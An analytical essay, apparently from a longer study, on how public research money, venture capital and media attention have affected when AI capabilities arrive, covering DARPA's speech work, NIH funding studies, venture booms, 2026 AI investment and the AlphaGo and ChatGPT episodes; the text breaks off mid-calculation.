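Dictation was the clearest success among the capabilities DARPA funded. James and Janet Baker worked on it in the early 1970s as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, under DARPA's $3 million-a-year speech programme. Most of their colleagues tried to give the computer knowledge about the speaker and the subject. The Bakers used only statistics, as did Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, and the Bakers' program soon outperformed the others.

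They moved to IBM in 1975. There they built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour on a large computer to work out one sentence. If a spoken sentence lasts five seconds, the program was 720 times too slow. At one doubling of computer speed every two years, closing that gap takes

2 × log₂(720) ≈ 19 years

The Bakers left IBM in 1979 and later founded Dragon Systems, which in July 1997 released the first general dictation program for ordinary speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, because Dragon had to handle far more words on a much smaller computer, and its methods had improved. Still, the delay is about what we would expect if the Bakers were mostly waiting for hardware.

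Public money probably did little to shorten that wait, but it may have kept Dragon in business. Exxon, which employed the Bakers after IBM, gave up on speech recognition within three years. Dragon got through the 1980s on custom work, simpler products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. Without those contracts, another company might have had to rebuild the same expertise in the 1990s. But IBM released a rival program a month after Dragon's, so users would not have waited much longer.

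### What DARPA did well

AI began as a field with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that brought the field's founders together, and the Bell Labs and IBM researchers involved gave the subject credibility. In 1962 DARPA opened a computing office, which turned a few small projects into a large field.

The National Research Council credits DARPA most for its patience in those early years. DARPA picked a few universities, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and supported them for decades. At MIT, about a third of a $2.3 million-a-year computing project went to AI, with few specific objectives. Researchers could move freely between language, vision and reasoning, and their students went on to build AI groups elsewhere. Many of the objectives took much longer to reach than anyone had expected, so a funder that wanted results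 in three years would have ended its support.

The Council also concludes that funders should support competing approaches. The best speech programs used techniques from statisticians and engineers, many of whom did not think of themselves as AI researchers. The common speech tests that Charles Wayne later organised for DARPA spread good techniques quickly, but the Council notes that they may also have narrowed the range of approaches, since every group soon adopted whatever had won the last test.

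The Council is less convincing when it calls the returns on DARPA's AI funding "clearly enormous". It admits that the benefits are hard to measure, and it relied partly on interviews with heads of AI centres that had benefited from the money. Nobody knows how large the field would have been without the agency. The training is the strongest part of the case, because companies have little reason to pay for years of general education when rivals can then hire the people they trained.

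### Can an agency make a technology ripe?

*ARPA and SCI* takes a more modest view of what an agency like DARPA can do. DARPA's programme managers could spot a technology that was nearly ready, pay for the missing piece and connect people who did not know each other. Gwern compares this to surfing, where the skill is in catching a wave that is already coming. On this view, no agency of DARPA's size could have produced good self-driving cars in 1990, because they needed computers thousands of times faster and methods that could use them. Both depended on a worldwide industry far larger than the agency could fund.

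Roland and Shiman expected people and politics to explain the programme's record, but concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that the technology explained more. Management changes and interference from Congress did some harm, but the expert systems would not have scaled under better managers either.

The argument is persuasive about ten-year deadlines but weaker over longer periods, because public money also helped to get the hardware ready. A service called MOSIS, which the programme supported, turned students' and researchers' designs into working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars. It combined many designs in one batch to share the cost, and handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. Its users included the designers of an early graphics chip, a forerunner of the GPUs that trained AlexNet. The video game market later funded most of the progress in GPUs, so MOSIS may have saved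 only a little time. But although nobody at DARPA had planned it, MOSIS contributed to the hardware that made deep learning practical more than 20 years later.

Strategic Computing also favoured expert systems over neural networks, which ripeness doesn't explain. Judging by Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader, a few million dollars for neural networks could have brought some modest capabilities forward in the late 1980s. DARPA's managers were following respected experts, who thought expert systems were ready for use.

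Medicine also shows the difference between exploiting a technology and making it ready to exploit. During the Second World War, an American government committee organised the mass production of penicillin within a few years. It set targets, paid for everything from laboratory work to factories, and passed information between the teams. But scientists already knew that penicillin killed bacteria, while DARPA's vehicle builders had no comparable discovery to scale up.

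### Paying scientists to change topic

A government that wants a new capability has to find people to work on it, and most scientists already have a topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to get them to switch, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency for medical research. Most NIH grants go to ideas that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. It usually sets aside $2–3 million for each call.

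Myers used text-comparison software to score how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the subject of each funding call. Some calls offered more money than others, and some attracted more rivals. Myers then used data on who applied to which calls to estimate how much extra money made up for a less familiar subject.

It took a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation, the typical spread in how far new projects lie from old ones. Such a move is small. In an example from Myers's online appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation further away is a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also tested in monkeys.

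People often quote this result in dollars. A 2018 draft abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of the same small move at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that the amount is substantial. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers gives about $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work, which is more than any common NIH grant. The fourfold ratio is the best figure to use because it appears in both the draft and the published appendix.

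Whether researchers applied for a funding call depended far more on how close it was to their earlier work than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having earlier work in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on applying as having work at the 80th percentile. Winners moved towards the call's subject and published more than losers with equally good proposals, but both effects faded after four or five years.

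Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A scientist with a 10% chance of $2 million expects $200,000, and a funder could quadruple that by offering either $8 million at the same odds or a 40% chance of the original grant. It can therefore attract scientists to a new subject without making grants enormous, but a budget that would support 100 scientists on their usual topics supports about 25 if each needs four times as much to move.

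Myers found that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists apply for them. However, *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, points out that this productivity advantage disappears once Myers accounts for differences between scientists and fields. So the grants seem to attract productive scientists rather than make anyone more productive.

Researchers can probably switch topics more easily in AI than in biology. A single piece of equipment in a biology laboratory can cost over $100,000 and be useless for another topic, whereas the same chips can train a network on speech or on pictures. When the group at the Stanford Research Institute switched from neural networks to robots in the 1960s, it learned the new methods partly by hiring one student. But AI researchers who switch still stand to lose years of specialised knowledge, and a long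 programme may spend less by training new people than by persuading established researchers to change topics.

### What more or less public money does

Scientists with better ideas tend to get more money, so comparing well-funded and poorly funded work exaggerates the effect of the money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) used the NIH's rules to avoid this problem. Expert panels organised by scientific subject score proposals, but separate institutes, each with its own diseases and budget, pay for them. Of two proposals with similar scores, one can therefore be funded and the other rejected because one institute has more money left. Sampat reports that an extra $10 million of this accidental funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies.

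About half of the extra patents concerned diseases outside the institute's responsibility. This makes it hard for a funder to aim at a particular capability, and anyone who counts only the intended results will miss about half of the benefit. Most links between grants and patents are also indirect. Only 8% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, but 31% produce an article that a company's patent later cites.

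Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) studied how a 40% smaller NIH might have affected American drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. They used the experts' scores to identify the earlier grants that would have gone unfunded, roughly the weakest 40%. Just over half of the drugs had a patent citing work from at least one of these grants. For about 12% of the drugs, a quarter of the cited publications would have lost their funding.

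A patent can cite dozens of papers, and the company might have developed the same drug without one of them, so the 12% is probably a better guide than the figure of one half to how many drugs were at serious risk. The study cannot show whether those drugs would have come later or not at all, or whether private firms and charities would have paid for some of the missing research. Sampat thinks the evidence favours the view that public and private research support each other, and calls for more evidence.

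Extra public money also seems to help start projects more than it helps finish them. Blume-Kohout (2012) compared NIH spending on 67 groups of diseases with later drug trials. More spending was followed by more early trials, which test safety in a few people, but not by a reliable increase in the late trials a drug must pass before sale. This is only a correlation, but it resembles Strategic Computing, where money produced many prototypes.

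How a funder treats failure matters too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives scientists long grants and lets them change direction. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared its scientists with similar ones on NIH grants and found that they wrote more papers that were highly cited and more that flopped. Greenblatt and Azoulay (2025) found that the NIH is less likely to renew grants for risky work, especially for new researchers. If deep learning needed dozens of failed attempts before anything worked, a funder that punishes failure would have been poorly suited to funding it.

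### How far this applies to AI

Economists study medicine largely because its records let them follow money from a grant to a paper, a patent and an approved drug. AI has no comparable records, since many advances appear as free papers and code and some companies keep their methods secret. For example, a count of patents would have missed most of the value of backpropagation.

New drugs must go through long trials and regulatory review, so a cut to medical research may take decades to show up in approved drugs. A new AI method can become a product within months, so the effects of public funding could appear sooner in AI, although neural networks needed public support for many years before they were of much use to anyone.

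The largest difference between medical and AI research is the role of private funding. The NIH is the world's largest public funder of research, and companies depend on it for much of the basic science behind drugs. Public money played a similar role in AI when DARPA supplied most American funding. The US government's 2026 request for AI research is about ten times what it spent in 1988, without adjusting for inflation, but technology companies now spend so much more that the government has far less influence over the field than it once had.

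The finding that public research helps in unexpected places probably applies to AI too, because general AI methods spread even more easily than discoveries about a disease. However, the figure of 2.3 patents per $10 million can't be applied to AI.

### Cuts and public computers in 2025 and 2026

The study of a smaller NIH responded to the American government's 2026 budget plan, which proposed cutting the agency's budget by about 40%. The health department, which includes the NIH, gave out about $2 billion in AI grants in 2024. If all of those grants shrank by 40%, AI research would lose about $800 million a year.

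For the largest language models that would hardly matter. For a capability that only public agencies care about, such as recognising a rare disease on a scan, it could matter a great deal. The formula for a whole field gives a rough idea. If research effort grows 40% a year and public money pays for a share s of it, a lasting 40% cut to that money delays the field by

−ln(1 − 0.4s) / ln(1.4) years

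The delay is about six weeks if public money makes up 10% of funding, and about a year and a half if it makes up all of it. This calculation leaves out the students who never enter the field. They may be the largest loss, since much of DARPA's success came from training.

Governments are also paying for computers that academic researchers can use. An American pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, began in 2024 and shares out computing time from public agencies and private companies. Britain opened a public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at top speed. If one team had the whole machine and ran it at 40% of that speed, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take

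2 × 10^25 / (5,400 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 9.3 million seconds

or about three and a half months. So in 2025 the machine could repeat, in terms of compute, what OpenAI had done in 2022. In practice many projects share it, and each gets much less.

Public computers on this scale are unlikely to make the most advanced capabilities arrive sooner, because companies will usually have reached them first. They could speed up smaller capabilities that companies ignore, like the program for reading parish registers. They could also let researchers test ideas that look poor until someone tries them on a larger model. MOSIS gave similar help to people who had chip designs but no factory to make them.

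The schemes are too new to have much of a record, but economists could measure their effect much as they did at the NIH. Where more groups apply than a computer can serve, some good proposals will narrowly miss out. Comparing those groups a few years later with the ones that narrowly got in would show whether the extra compute led to results that the others did not achieve without it.

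## What does venture capital speed up, and what does it pass over?

Public agencies can support a line of research for decades, but a venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers raise money from pension funds, university endowments and other large investors, and spend it on shares in young companies over the first three to five years. Before the fund closes, they have to sell the shares to a bigger company or on the stock market and pay out the proceeds. The research review *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) puts the usual wait for a successful sale at seven to ten years.

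Most venture-backed companies disappoint their investors. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites estimates that about half end up worth nothing to their investors, and that a tenth of investments bring in 85% of the returns. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had turned it into $4 billion by 2005. A partner at Bessemer, another leading firm, had refused to meet Google's founders, who were renting his friend's garage.

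### Which projects suit a fund

A venture capital fund needs companies that could become very large, because a few successes have to pay for all the failures. Suppose a $500 million fund aims to triple its investors' money and owns 20% of each company when it sells its stake. Its companies must then be worth $7.5 billion in total. A company that reads parish registers and is certain to be worth $50 million would bring in $10 million, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion the fund needs.

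A longer wait also raises the price at which an investor needs to sell. An investor who wants a 25% annual return has to sell at 1.6 times the purchase price after two years, 4.8 times after seven and 28 times after fifteen.

Funds pay in stages, called rounds, so that they can stop when a company does badly. Suppose that a project costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of creating a company worth $1 billion. An investor who pays for everything at the start gets back $50 million on average, and loses half the money. Now suppose that a $5 million prototype would show whether the idea is promising. One prototype in ten works, and half of the projects with a working prototype go on to succeed. The investor pays the other $95 million only if the prototype works, so the average cost is

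$5 million + 0.1 × $95 million = $14.5 million

and the average return is still $50 million. The early test turns a bad investment into a very good one without improving the technology at all.

Venture capital suits AI projects that can show a convincing result before they need the next round of funding. A small team can often adapt an existing model and have paying customers within months, and PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* gives AI's "rapid development cycles" as a reason for optimism about young companies. Cloud computing had a similar effect after 2006, when start-ups could begin renting computers instead of buying them. But a method that looks poor until it is used to train a very large model can't be tested cheaply at an early stage. This was true of neural networks for years, and a fund would probably have passed them over.

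### When later investors stay away

Paying in stages creates financing risk, the danger that later investors may not invest even if the company has done everything it promised. Suppose a project needs $10 million now and $10 million in each of two later rounds, and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $200 million at the end. It costs $30 million and returns $40 million on average, so it is worth funding.

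Now suppose there is a 30% chance at each later round that investors have lost interest in the field, and that the company then closes with nothing to sell. The averages become

return: 0.7 × 0.7 × $40 million = $19.6 million

cost: $10 million + 0.7 × $10 million + 0.49 × $10 million = $21.9 million

The project now loses money, so a sensible investor refuses to fund the first round, even though the technology and the market are as good as before. If the company could get its result with only one later round, at $15 million per round, the project would still gain $2.5 million on average. Financing risk therefore does the most harm to projects that need many rounds.

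An investor could avoid the risk by investing all $30 million at once, but would give up the chance to stop early. The fear can also be self-fulfilling. Janeway and colleagues describe a model in which funds with plenty of money reject sound companies only because they expect other funds to reject them later.

Something like this happened after the internet bubble burst in 2000. Funds that had invested heavily in information technology became more likely to stop supporting their other companies, such as those in biotechnology. In today's market, the AI label seems to reduce financing risk. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the American venture capital association, finds that 12.1% of AI companies that raised their first round in 2025 had raised a second by June 2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. AI companies may have had more to show by then, so financing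 risk may not explain the whole gap.

### What happens in a boom

If financing risk keeps investors away from unusual projects, they should take more chances when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this on 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They split the 80 quarters into a more active half and a less active half, based on how many start-ups got their first funding in each quarter.

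| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public only.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that companies funded during venture capital booms failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. If investors in a boom were only careless, failures would have increased without the bigger successes. The pattern held when they compared companies in the same industry that went public in the same year, and when they left out the bubble years 1998 to 2000.

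The pattern also held within individual venture firms, which made riskier investments in active quarters, so the arrival of inexperienced investors doesn't fully explain it. Experienced firms accounted for most of the bigger successes, while less experienced firms had the extra failures with little to offset them.

But an exciting new technology might both attract money and be risky. To separate the effect of money from that of the technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised 15 months to two years earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds tend to treat buyouts and venture capital as one category and increase or reduce both together. When venture activity rose for this reason, the start-ups were again riskier and more inventive, and the effect was even stronger.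 This is good evidence that money changes what investors choose, although general optimism about the economy could have affected both kinds of fund.

The effect on dates is smaller. Start-ups first funded in active quarters were 2.1 years old on average, compared with 2.4 in quieter ones, and the successful ones then took almost as long to go public as those funded in quieter times. A boom seems to help mainly by funding more attempts, and more unusual ones, rather than by making each attempt much faster.

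### Does the money lead or follow?

Waves of new companies can form without venture capital. Janeway and colleagues cite research on 46 products, from cars to penicillin, that reached the market before the venture capital industry existed. Each time, many companies rushed in, and most disappeared once it became clear what customers wanted. Venture funds have succeeded in only a few fields, mainly computing and biotechnology. In both, the American government had paid for much of the science. It also bought many of the first microchips, for the military and the space programme, and helped patients pay for new drugs.

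Some of the extra money in a boom just goes into higher prices for the same start-ups. By one estimate in the review, doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised the price of start-ups by 7–20%. But venture-backed companies hold far more than their share of the most cited American patents, and their lead over other companies shrinks in downturns.

Venture capital usually seems to follow a scientific advance, then affect how many versions of it people try. If so, it is important for turning a working method into products, but much less important for finding the method. But nearly all the evidence comes from patents and company sales, which miss many advances in AI.

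### Where the money went in 2026

American venture investment reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and AI companies received 86% of it:

| | All venture investment | AI | Everything else | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $156 billion | $38 billion | $118 billion | 25% |
| 2021 | $359 billion | $121 billion | $237 billion | 34% |
| 2023 | $166 billion | $71 billion | $96 billion | 42% |
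| 2025 | $319 billion | $209 billion | $110 billion | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $413 billion | $356 billion | $57 billion | 86% |

The AI and total figures come from PitchBook-NVCA, and the rest are calculated from them. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in venture funding in the first nine months. That implies a share of about 69% for the third quarter alone, which is close to the worldwide share of "almost two thirds" reported for the same quarter in *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026). The record share earlier in the year came from a few very large rounds.

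Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter, 73% of all American venture capital (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic alone received 53% of the money in the first half of the year, according to *Venture Capital Has Never Been This Concentrated* (Silverio, 2026). The headline sums somewhat overstate the new money, because $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round came from earlier commitments.

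Rounds of this size have little in common with a venture fund's small early tests. In PitchBook-NVCA's report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compares them to private infrastructure finance, with its very large payments and long waits. Much of the money comes from companies that sell chips or cloud computing, which, unlike venture funds, have no ten-year deadline.

### Whether AI crowds out everything else

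Silverio argues that AI's share threatens the range of American innovation, and notes that funding for other companies has halved since 2021, an exceptional boom year. The timing does not fit well with AI having caused that fall. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, when AI investment was falling too. Since then AI investment has tripled, while investment in everything else has risen slightly, to nearly its 2019 level without adjusting for inflation. Other fields might have recovered faster without AI, but there is no sign in the totals that AI took money they already had.

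PitchBook also applies the AI label broadly. Its list of AI companies includes Stripe, which processes payments, and Notion, which makes note-taking software. As more companies add AI to their products, the "everything else" column shrinks even if investors don't change what they fund. Large sums still go to other fields. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) includes companies working on nuclear fusion, small reactors and radioactive cancer drugs, each of which raised at least $300 million.

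Crowding out within AI is harder to rule out. Janeway and colleagues discuss a 2021 study by Bernstein and others, which found that when more money went into late rounds after 2014, fewer start-ups got early funding. The drop was larger in industries where late-stage money had grown most, possibly because a few large investors prefer making bigger investments to making more of them. Early investors would then crowd into the companies most likely to receive one, and fewer approaches would be tried.

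So far, 2026 has not followed that pattern. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of the year, which puts 2026 on course for a record. But many new companies build products on models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained, so these companies may not be trying many different methods.

New laboratories pursuing other approaches have also raised large sums. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on larger models. The company raised $2 billion in April 2025 with no product. It raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which builds models that predict how the physical world changes,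 raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company for AI in engineering and manufacturing, raised $12 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026).

Safe Superintelligence's and Prometheus's rounds are small next to those of the largest AI companies, and together come to about 4% of American AI venture investment in the first nine months of 2026. But the $5 billion round is still more than 150 times the $30 million that might have paid for an early AlexNet programme in 2002. It also went to a laboratory without an early product, which fits the finding that investors take bigger risks when money is plentiful.

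However, the founders are among the most famous people in the field or the richest in the world. Their success in raising money is weak evidence that an unknown group with an equally strange idea could do the same. In 2002 Sutskever was a student and LeCun's approach was out of fashion, and researchers in a similar position today may still be short of money. If AI researchers are as reluctant to change topic as the medical scientists Myers studied, more money would not quickly draw others to their ideas.

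### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show what happens when a capability takes longer than a fund can wait. Google started its project, later called Waymo, in 2009. Several companies then announced dates:

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Chosen passengers rode in 2017 with an employee at the wheel; driverless rides opened to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
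| Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date, and began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars for taxi services by 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford was backing, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | The company stopped funding its taxi business, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion |

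Waymo had raised $27.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. More than half came in a single round early that year, long after the cars worked. The figure leaves out whatever Google spent before 2020, when Waymo first took money from outside investors. A ten-year venture fund that started in 2009 would have ended before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. Google could keep funding the work because its advertising business made large profits.

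Venture funds helped start the driverless car industry. They backed Cruise in 2013 and got their money out when General Motors bought it in 2016, years before it had a driverless service. A fund can support a capability that takes many years to develop if a large company is willing to buy the unfinished work and pay for the rest. The work then depends on the buyer continuing to fund it, and General Motors eventually stopped funding Cruise's driverless service.

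It is less clear how much Google's money changed the arrival date. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, began charging for fully driverless rides in 2022. Google brought the capability forward by about two years if Baidu would have moved as fast without Google's example, and by more if Baidu and the others entered the field because Google had shown it was promising. The failures at Ford and General Motors suggest that companies would not have met the deadlines of 2017 to 2021 with more money alone.

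### Where revenue takes over

For the largest AI developers, even record venture rounds now last only a short time. Anthropic's spending on compute, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, is growing about 1.4-fold a quarter by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, the $50 billion of new money in Anthropic's record round would cover

$10 billion + $14 billion + $20 billion = $44 billion

for three quarters, and run out a few weeks into the fourth. The company can keep up that growth only if customers pay for most of it, or if lenders and shareholders expect them to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to sell shares to the public, which would give them access to far more money than venture funds manage.

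Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fund AI with loans and money from their other businesses, so their pace depends more on how much customers will pay for AI, and how much investors expect customers to pay, than on the venture market. Venture capital still largely determines how fast laboratories like Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs can move, which have little or nothing to sell while they look for a new method.

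## Does public attention move the money, and does that change the dates?

Investors, officials and company boards follow the news, so a widely reported advance in AI might make later advances arrive sooner. For that to happen, the advance must draw attention, the attention must bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the money must change what researchers build. There is good evidence that events draw attention, some evidence that attention moves money, and very little evidence on whether that money changes when capabilities arrive.

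*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured attention by counting articles on a set of news websites before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842.

Over longer periods, attention and progress match less well. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) tracked 30 years of news articles. Coverage of AI fell from 1987, at the start of another AI winter, to a low in 1995, two years before Dragon Systems released its dictation program. Coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, three years before AlexNet.

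### Does attention bring money?

Some of the best measurements again come from medical research. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) used data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 to study how patients' groups influence the NIH's research spending. The groups lobby members of Congress, who then add requests for research on particular diseases to the reports that accompany budget bills. The NIH seems to respond to these requests only through its calls for research on subjects it has chosen, which produce less than a third of its grants.

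NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying at 3–15% of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases. If attention accounted for the same share of funding in a branch of AI whose research effort grows 40% a year, it would bring capabilities forward by one to six months, according to the earlier formula for a whole field.

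Even this may overstate the effect of attention, because some of the money might have come anyway. Lobbying was more likely to coincide with a change in funding when the science looked promising. Agencies can also broaden what Congress requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, but Myers notes that the NIH's call for a vaccine also covered many other viruses and bacteria. The journalist Virginia Hughes reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2013 that when budgets shrink, one disease gains at another's expense.

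Venture capital funds seem to respond to the press too. *The role of media memorability in facilitating startups' access to venture capital* (Toschi, Torrisi and Fronzetti Colladon, 2025) studied 197 British start-ups working on very small devices and materials. It scored each company on how often its name appeared in the news, how distinctive the words around it were, and how well it connected separate topics. Companies with higher scores were more likely to get venture capital. But journalists also look for promising companies, so the coverage may not have caused the investment.

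Earlier studies disagree about whether publicity attracts funding. Toschi and colleagues cite Naumovska and Harmon, who found that press coverage of companies set up to buy other firms had no clear effect beyond what investors could read in official filings. They also cite Mochkabadi and others, who found that prominent coverage helped crowdfunding ventures with modest innovations but not those with radical ones. If the crowdfunding result holds for AI, publicity would do little for an unusual method that most experts distrust, as they did neural networks in 2002.

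Press coverage may matter more when investors enter a field they don't know. *Hot Markets, Sociocognitive Cues, and New Market Entry* (2024) examined American venture investments from 1990 to 2016 and found that funds take cues from the news media as well as their own contacts when they enter unfamiliar industries. In AI, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) report in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that investors Lipton worked with were sometimes drawn to start-ups because the press had covered the start-ups' research.

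### AlphaGo and the plans of 2016 and 2017

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two days later, South Korea's government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023). President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI before it was too late.

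A government can hardly design a programme of that size in two days. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* reports that the research centre, the main part of the plan, was already in preparation and that the AlphaGo match sped it up. Still, the Korean economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that the government had given AI little attention before the match. So the match probably affected the size of the programme as well as when it was announced.

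An effect on capabilities is much harder to find. Private investment in Korean AI companies had been rising since 2014, two years before the match, and in 2021 alone it reached $2.76 billion, more than three times the whole public programme. McFaul and colleagues rank South Korea third in the world for AI patents and eleventh for research papers, but their counts start in 2010 and so include six years of work from before the match.

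China's response took longer, and more of it was already under way:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The internet company Baidu opened an institute for deep learning |
| 2015 | Baidu's head proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies published a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China's leaders approved the drafting of a national AI plan |
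| February 2017 | AI joined the government's list of research megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player |
| July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, published the national plan |

Most of these dates come from *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). Officials had probably started on the May 2016 plan before the match, since it came out so soon afterward. But two professors who advised on the national plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy. Axios (2017) reported that the authorities blocked live coverage of AlphaGo's later match against Ke Jie, so the public's excitement may have mattered less than the officials' own.

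The plan's figure of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030 was a target for the output of China's core AI industry, not a budget. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the plan mainly directed an existing system of state venture funds towards AI. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the plan partly as an attempt by the science ministry to regain control of work that others had already begun.

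In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee gives the plan more credit. Lee writes that Chinese venture investors answered the government's call in 2017, when China's share of the world's venture funding for AI rose to 48%, from 11% the year before. But the government published the plan on 20 July, more than halfway through the year, so it cannot explain the whole rise. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) also points out that China's large technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

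The attention may have influenced which capabilities China pursued more than how fast it pursued them. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI as a set of separate uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese companies went on to dominate the world market for facial recognition. But ChatGPT showed that, even after years of heavy investment, they had fallen behind in language models.

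National plans of this kind also tend to aim for a capability that somebody else has already built, so they can change which country has it but not when it first arrives. Money can bring an arrival date forward only if it reaches a group working on something new.

### ChatGPT and the year its model spent in plain sight

ChatGPT drew far more attention than earlier models, although it was not much more capable. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022. Jan Leike, one of its developers, told MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that outside programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, another developer, said ChatGPT did not score very differently on standard tests but was easier to use. OpenAI had added examples of conversation to its training and put it on a free website.

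Those changes did improve the product. In November 2022, ordinary people got a useful chatbot that could answer follow-up questions, but programmers who could write careful instructions had had much the same capability for months. Lack of money does not explain the gap, because the expensive training was already finished.

Willison (2025) recounts a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products. The company changed its mind in November, after those products had failed to catch on with its own staff and Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, had set off a burst of activity in AI. Attention to Stable Diffusion may therefore have helped bring forward the chatbot's release.

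Investment grew more slowly than media attention. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2022, about the same in 2023, and around $230 billion in 2024. American venture investment in AI was lower in 2023 than in 2021 because investors were cutting back on start-ups of every kind, but AI's share of all venture investment rose. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, but it had been backing the company since 2019, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers.

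The extra money seems to have gone more clearly into buildings and chips than into research. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that companies more exposed to AI increased their capital spending faster than others from late 2025 to mid-2026, but their spending on research and development showed no clear difference after adjusting for industry and other characteristics. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found a link between venture capital and AI hiring a year later when it compared countries in one particular way, but the link disappeared in other versions of the analysis.

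A rough calculation gives an idea of what ChatGPT's fame may have been worth. It cannot have brought GPT-4 forward, since OpenAI had trained that model before the chatbot came out. For later models, suppose that the attention doubled the whole field's spending on compute. If compute would otherwise have grown 3.75-fold a year (1.5-fold from better chips and 2.5-fold from investment), capabilities would arrive

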